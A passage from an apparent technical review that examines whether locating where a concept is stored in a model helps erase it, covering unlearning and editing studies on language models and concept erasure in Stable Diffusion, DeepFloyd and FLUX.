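Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *LACUNA* and reached a more favourable conclusion. They planted the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in known weights of two OLMo models, keeping the details to forget in separate weights from those to retain. Three existing unlearning methods located the planted details poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of them scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. A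 simple method given the true location scored 0.915.

That method also better resisted an attack in which Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and then asked repeatedly for the forgotten ones. Fewer email addresses resurfaced when the unlearning had been confined to the true location. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well, despite having almost no localization precision. The methods also used different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference.

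Boglioni and colleagues may disagree with Lee and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues tested whether a model forgets and what it retains, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten details. Editing the wrong location might hide knowledge but leave it recoverable. If so, localization would matter most when an erasure has to survive later fine-tuning, which few of the diffusion comparisons test.

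Storing the two kinds of details in separate weights probably helped too. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. With two of the three unlearning methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one at the same level of forgetting. The third method showed only a small difference. An ordinary image generator doesn't separate Van Gogh from Monet in this way, so erasing one painter's style might do more damage there than in LACUNA, even with perfect information about where the style is stored.

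### What carries over to image generators

The warning against treating a successful edit as proof of localization applies directly to diffusion models. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a search for edits to a single attention head that make a language model more truthful. Edits to five of 24 randomly chosen heads worked as well as edits to the 16 heads that localization had selected. Likewise, erasing Van Gogh's style by editing the layers that localization selected gives no evidence that the style is localized there until someone has tried the same edit on other layers.

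The finding that almost any layer works for editing applies less well to diffusion models. In GPT-J, editing a layer changes what every later layer receives about the subject. In Stable Diffusion, each cross-attention layer reads the text encoder's output directly, so any layer that an eraser doesn't edit still receives "Van Gogh" unchanged. The choice of layer also matters within the text encoder, as tests of DiffQuickFix showed, but tracing finds the same layer there for every kind of concept, so a fact-by-fact test would have no variation between concepts to use.

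In their experiment with planted knowledge, Lee and colleagues edited only feedforward layers, as Hase and colleagues did, whereas most concept erasers edit attention. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components mattered for a task while they fine-tuned two language models. The important attention components changed much more during training than the feedforward ones. If diffusion models behave the same way, a location found before fine-tuning could be even less useful for cross-attention than it was for the feedforward layers in the Lee and Hase studies.

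Image generators also run the denoiser many times for one picture. Tracing restores a layer at every step, and an edit to the weights acts at every step, so small effects can build up or cancel out. Masked diffusion language models, which fill in missing words over several steps, offer a partial comparison. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and editing success across the layers of one model, LLaDA. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Generating in steps therefore doesn't by itself determine whether tracing and editing success agree. These correlations also compare layers, as Meng and colleagues did, and don't test whether the best layer differs from fact to fact.

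Finally, a question about Madrid has one correct answer, and the model gives it a probability. A prompt for a Van Gogh has countless acceptable pictures, and two random seeds can differ more in style than a weak edit would change either of them. A fair repeat of the experiment would need many seeds per concept and a score such as CSD in place of the probability. If $S$ is the average similarity to Van Gogh's style, the success of an erasure could be

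$$E = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{anchor}}}$$

where $S_{\text{anchor}}$ is the unedited model's score when the prompt asks only for "a painting". A value of 1 would mean that the edited model's pictures resemble a Van Gogh no more than its ordinary paintings did. Noise in these scores would weaken any correlation with tracing, so a null result would be harder to interpret than it was in GPT-J.

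## Why the located layer and the best layer to edit can differ

In GPT-J, knowing where causal tracing located a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The possible explanations have different consequences for image generators. Some imply that the located layer is only one of many places where an edit would work, others imply that it is the right place but hard to change, and one implies that the concept has no single location.

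### Cancelling a concept from a layer that doesn't store it

A generator might have three layers, A, B and C, and produce the concept whenever their contributions add up to at least 1. With a clean prompt, A and B each contribute 1 and C contributes 0. With a corrupted prompt, all three contribute 0.

| Run | A | B | C | Total | Concept appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
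| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Corrupted prompt, A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Corrupted prompt, B restored | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Clean prompt, A deleted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Clean prompt, C set to −1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | No |

Causal tracing identifies layers A and B because restoring either one is enough to bring the concept back. Neither is necessary, so deleting only A leaves the concept in the image. Setting layer C to −1.5 removes the concept, even though C stored nothing about it.

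A and B form what Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate. Researchers have found similar arrangements in language models, where backup attention heads take over a task when the head that normally does it is disabled. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. If an eraser disables only the located layer, other layers could compensate in the same way.

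If the concept needed a total of 2 instead of 1, A and B would form an AND gate, which tracing can miss. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes another problem with searches that restore components one after another and leave each one restored after ruling it out. Restoring A changes nothing, so the search rules A out. Restoring B then brings the concept back, so the search finds only B. If it had started with B, it would have found only A.

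The toy case also shows how the best place to edit can depend on something that tracing doesn't measure. An edit has to lower the total from 2 to just under 1, and any layer can supply the reduction. But the damage to other content may differ. Suppose that lowering a layer's contribution by $d$ causes damage of $hd^2$, where $h$ is 4 for A and B, which many other concepts use, and 1 for C. For a total reduction of 1, the damage would be:

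| Layers edited | Reduction in each | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| A and B | ½ and ½ | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | ⅙, ⅙ and ⅔ | 0.67 |

Editing exactly the located layers does twice as much damage as editing C, and changing all three slightly does the least. These results assume that damage grows with the square of the change. If every edited layer instead added a large fixed amount of damage, editing fewer layers would be better.

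Hase and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in GPT-J. A transformer builds up information about a fact over many layers, and an edit to one layer may override what five or ten others have contributed. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The best reason they give to doubt it is that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Where new information enters should therefore matter, and they leave the question to future work.

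Some evidence supports the idea that edits can work by overriding a concept. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* found that edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the full model. In Stable Diffusion, Nguyen and colleagues erased objects by doubling the weights that work against them, which is much like setting C to −1.5. But overriding has limits in image generators. DiffQuickFix had no effect in 11 of the text encoder's 12 self-attention layers, and CeFlune removed more when it trained located modules than when it trained random ones.

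### An edit applies to every prompt

Tracing and prompt swapping affect only the images generated during the experiment, but editing the weights affects the output for every later prompt. A layer can therefore have a strong effect in the experiment and still be a bad place to edit.

Patching experiments detect only what differs between the prompts they compare. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about the country each leads. Patching finds the components that distinguish the two people and misses any that deal with political leaders in general. Comparing "Van Gogh" with "Monet" would likewise miss the parts of an image generator that respond to both painters in the same way. It also wouldn't show what else a located layer does for prompts about dogs or beaches.

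The gap between activations and weights may be narrower than this suggests. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that, in a language model's feedforward layer, a patch along a single direction has an equivalent weight edit. Let $u$ be the activation that reaches the layer's output matrix $W$ at the patched token, and let $\delta$ be the vector that the patch adds to the layer's output. The edited matrix

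$$\hat W = W + \delta r^\top, \qquad r^\top u = 1$$

adds the same $\delta$ at that token. For any other activation $x$ it adds $(r^\top x)\,\delta$, where the patch would have added nothing. The paper chooses the edit that keeps this extra contribution as small as possible on average. With $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ over ordinary activations, the solution and the unwanted change that remains are

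$$r = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}u}{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|(r^\top x)\,\delta\|^2 = \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}$$

Localization measures how much $\delta$ changes the output. Spillover also depends on the denominator, which is large when the concept's activation is unlike those of ordinary prompts. Suppose $u$ has length 1 and the component of ordinary activations along $u$ varies independently of their other components. If the mean square of that component is 1, the mean squared change to other outputs equals the squared change to the target's output. If it is 0.01, the mean squared change to other outputs is a hundredth as large. Two layers could therefore look equally important in a causal trace but differ this much in how much spillover an edit causes.

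The equivalence is harder to use in a denoiser. Image activations change at every step, so most layers have no single $u$ for the concept. The key and value matrices of a U-Net's cross-attention layers are the exception, because they receive the same text vectors at every step.

Fine-tuning can also change which components matter, as Chen and colleagues found in language models. The change was large even for a task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. An erasure method that trains only the layers located beforehand may therefore freeze components that would have become important during training.

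Preventing that movement might also help, though. If unrestricted training shifts the work to layers that also serve other concepts, freezing those layers could protect those concepts. Chen and colleagues trained their models to master tasks while keeping existing abilities, so their results don't show whether freezing would do more good than harm when erasing a style from an image generator.

### Located in DeepFloyd, but hard to edit

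An edit can fail even when localization succeeds. LocoGen could change styles, objects and "facts" in DeepFloyd by swapping the prompt in a few neighbouring layers. But when Basu, Rezaei and colleagues applied LocoEdit's closed-form edit to the same layers, the model produced nonsensical pictures.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suspect that the T5 text encoder makes LocoEdit less effective because, unlike CLIP, it lets tokens attend to later ones. They plotted the attention in T5's last layer for "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and found that many tokens attended strongly to later words. Information about Van Gogh can therefore reach the vectors for "house" and "style", but LocoEdit redirects only the last token of the name.

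An edit that reached too few tokens would explain why Van Gogh's style might survive. It explains less well why the pictures stopped making sense, since it should leave a normal picture in the old style. The incoherence suggests that the edit changed vectors it was not meant to change. Two-way attention could also cause this if it makes the vectors within a prompt more alike, because the closed-form formula shifts each vector according to its overlap with the target.

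Basu, Rezaei and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis and don't test it. T5 may not be the whole problem, because UCE's closed-form edits removed most objects from FLUX, which also uses a T5 encoder. The evidence for DeepFloyd's locations is also weaker than for the other models, because the human raters who checked LocoGen's results saw no images from DeepFloyd. A useful test would be to fine-tune the located layers until their output matched that of a prompt swap. If this worked, the problem would be the closed-form edit rather than the choice of layers.

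### Memorized images may have no single location

Localized erasure also assumes that what it erases is stored in a specific part of the model. Research on memorized images has undermined this assumption, after first seeming to support it strongly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given their captions. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) traced this copying to individual neurons, meaning single outputs of the value matrices in cross-attention layers.

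NeMo first selects neurons that respond far more strongly or weakly to a memorized caption than to ordinary captions, along with the most active neurons in each layer. It switches these off until the copying stops, then switches them back on, first by layer and then individually, and keeps only those whose reactivation brings the copying back. For exact copies, the median was four neurons, and 28 captions depended on just one. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the similarity between the generated picture and the original from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical features. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80.

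*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all five from the NeMo paper, later challenged this conclusion. It tested whether text embeddings other than the caption's could still trigger the same image. It also tested Wanda, a method that removes individual weights from feedforward layers. The table gives the share of memorized images that the model copied in at least one of ten attempts.

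| Model | Weights removed by | Original caption | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Before any weights were removed, the captions reproduced 98% of the images in version 1.4 and all of them in version 2.0. The trigger embeddings apparently did not supply the images themselves, because comparable embeddings almost never reproduced images the model hadn't memorized. Both methods had therefore mostly cut the link between the caption and the image and left the image in the model.

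Kowalczuk and colleagues then looked for locality in three places. In the embedding space, 100 triggers for a single image were scattered more widely than the embeddings of 100 ordinary captions. Inside the U-Net, activations differed about as much between triggers for the same image as between captions for different memorized images. The pruning methods also selected different weights for different triggers. In most layers, the sets of weights that Wanda selected for two triggers of the same image shared less than 60% of their combined weights.

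The evidence from activations is weaker than it looks. Value matrices act directly on the text vectors, so scattered triggers should produce scattered activations there. The rest of the U-Net gave similar results, but the researchers compared activations only at the first denoising step, and the different routes could still converge at later steps.

NeMo and Wanda also located memorized images in different layers. NeMo selected neurons in four of the seven layers it examined, while Wanda selected weights in all of its layers. This comparison is weak evidence about locality, because NeMo searches only value matrices and Wanda only feedforward layers, so they could not have chosen the same weights. The layers NeMo selected were also fairly stable, with most of the selected neurons in the first layer. A memorized image could depend mainly on a few layers even if it is not stored in a fixed set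 of weights.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already warned that the neurons they found only trigger the copying, which other parts of the U-Net carry out. NeMo may have correctly located the route from one caption to the image, but the model could still produce the image by other routes once that one was removed.

Kowalczuk and colleagues had much more success when they trained the whole denoiser to respond to many triggers with similar pictures that weren't copies. Other triggers then recovered only 2% of the images in version 1.4, and image quality on ordinary captions improved slightly. LoRA fine-tuning did not work, which the researchers take as further evidence that removal requires changes throughout the model. But LoRA restricts the form of the weight changes as well as their number. Training a few layers without that restriction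 would test locality more directly.

These results may not extend to styles and objects. Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish removing a memorized image from erasing a concept, since a model should still be able to draw cars after losing a memorized photograph of one, but not after the concept is erased. In their test, 98% of the images were still recoverable after ESD and 97% after Concept Ablation, but neither method is designed to resist such triggers. A memorized image is also an extreme case because it is a single picture that the model can reproduce almost exactly, while a style covers many pictures and shares features with other styles.

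NeMo's results suggest, if anything, that looser content is less local. When the model had memorized only a template, such as a layout whose details vary, the median number of neurons a caption depended on rose from four to 21, and about a third of these captions depended on 50 or more. A painter's style is looser still, so it could be spread over many neurons. It could still be confined to a few blocks, because even a few blocks contain many neurons. In PixArt-α, swapping the prompt in four of the 28 blocks removed most artists' styles.

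Different prompts can also produce the same erased concept. For example, prompts such as "Starry Night painting" brought back Van Gogh's style after DiffQuickFix had erased it. It is not yet known whether such prompts depend on the same layers as prompts that name the style directly. An experimenter could find out by repeating the localization with several indirect prompts for the same style and measuring how much the located layers overlap.

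### Updating one layer and measuring another

An erasure method can change one layer and measure the result in another. DiffQuickFix uses the same layer for both, since its formula specifies what the edited matrix should output. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* introduces HiRM, which updates only the first of the 12 blocks in Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, where tracing had located visual attributes, but measures the result in the last block.

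Let $h_t^{(12)}$ be the representation of token $t$ in the last block, $T$ the number of tokens and $\theta_1$ the first block's weights. The random version of HiRM, HiRM-R, minimizes

$$L(\theta_1) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t^{(12)} - c\,\hat r_t\big\|^2$$

where $\hat r_t$ is a random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. The training signal passes back through 11 frozen blocks, so the first block learns whatever change will have the desired effect at the end. A second version, HiRM-S, replaces the random directions with the last block's representations of an anchor concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Nudity has no obvious anchor, so for that concept the target is the representation of a nude prompt with the nudity-related part subtracted.

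The developers first tried pushing the first block's own output in random directions. This almost eliminated nudity but ruined other pictures. They suggest that early blocks represent basic features shared by many concepts, which the encoder combines into specific meanings only later. The table shows the results when they moved the target to later blocks but still changed weights only in the first. Nudity is the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity, and the CLIP score is for everyday captions.

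| Block where training measures removal | Nudity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.8% | 31.0 |
| First (feedforward output) | 0.8% | 18.7 |
| Fourth (attention output) | 3.8% | 27.5 |
| Tenth (attention output) | 4.4% | 30.1 |
| Last (attention output) | 2.5% | 30.1 |

Moving the target to the late blocks preserved nearly all of the model's ability to follow other prompts. The exact choice of late block matters less than it appears from the table, because repeating the last row with other random seeds left nudity in 2.0% to 3.3% of pictures. The choice of where in the block to measure made a bigger difference, since measuring at the last block's feedforward output left nudity in 13.1% of pictures.

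These experiments show where to measure removal but not which layer to edit, because HiRM always updates the first block. Training the sixth block towards the same target might work equally well. Other fine-tuning methods also update weights in one place and measure the loss in another. ESD-x, for instance, updates cross-attention layers and measures its loss at the denoiser's output. Still, HiRM shows that a located layer can be a poor place to define the target for erasure, even if it is a good place to edit.

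The separation helped little on styles and objects. The next table gives results on UnlearnCanvas. "Removed" is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognized the target, and "kept" is accuracy on other concepts of the same kind.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
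| HiRM-R | 95.5% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| HiRM-S | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |

DiffQuickFix, which defines its target in the layer it edits, did slightly better than both versions of HiRM on styles. HiRM-S was ahead only in removing objects. All three encoder methods preserved related concepts far better than ESD and UCE did, but they also use different objectives, so the choice of layers may not explain the difference.

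HiRM's advantage was clearest for nudity. On a standard set of prompts for unsafe content, a detector found nudity in 17.8% of pictures from the original model, 2.0% after DiffQuickFix and 0.7% after HiRM-S. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 0.315 to 0.289 with DiffQuickFix and to 0.306 with HiRM-S. Nudity often depends on a combination of cues rather than a single name, which may be why it helps to measure removal after the encoder has combined them.

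The edited encoder also works in FLUX without further training, though less well. HiRM-R lowered the share of pictures with nudity from 4.5% to 3.2%. Concept Ablation, which changes the denoiser, lowered it to 1.8%, and combining the two lowered it to 1.1%. HiRM leaves FLUX's T5 encoder unchanged, so the T5 encoder can still pass on the concept.
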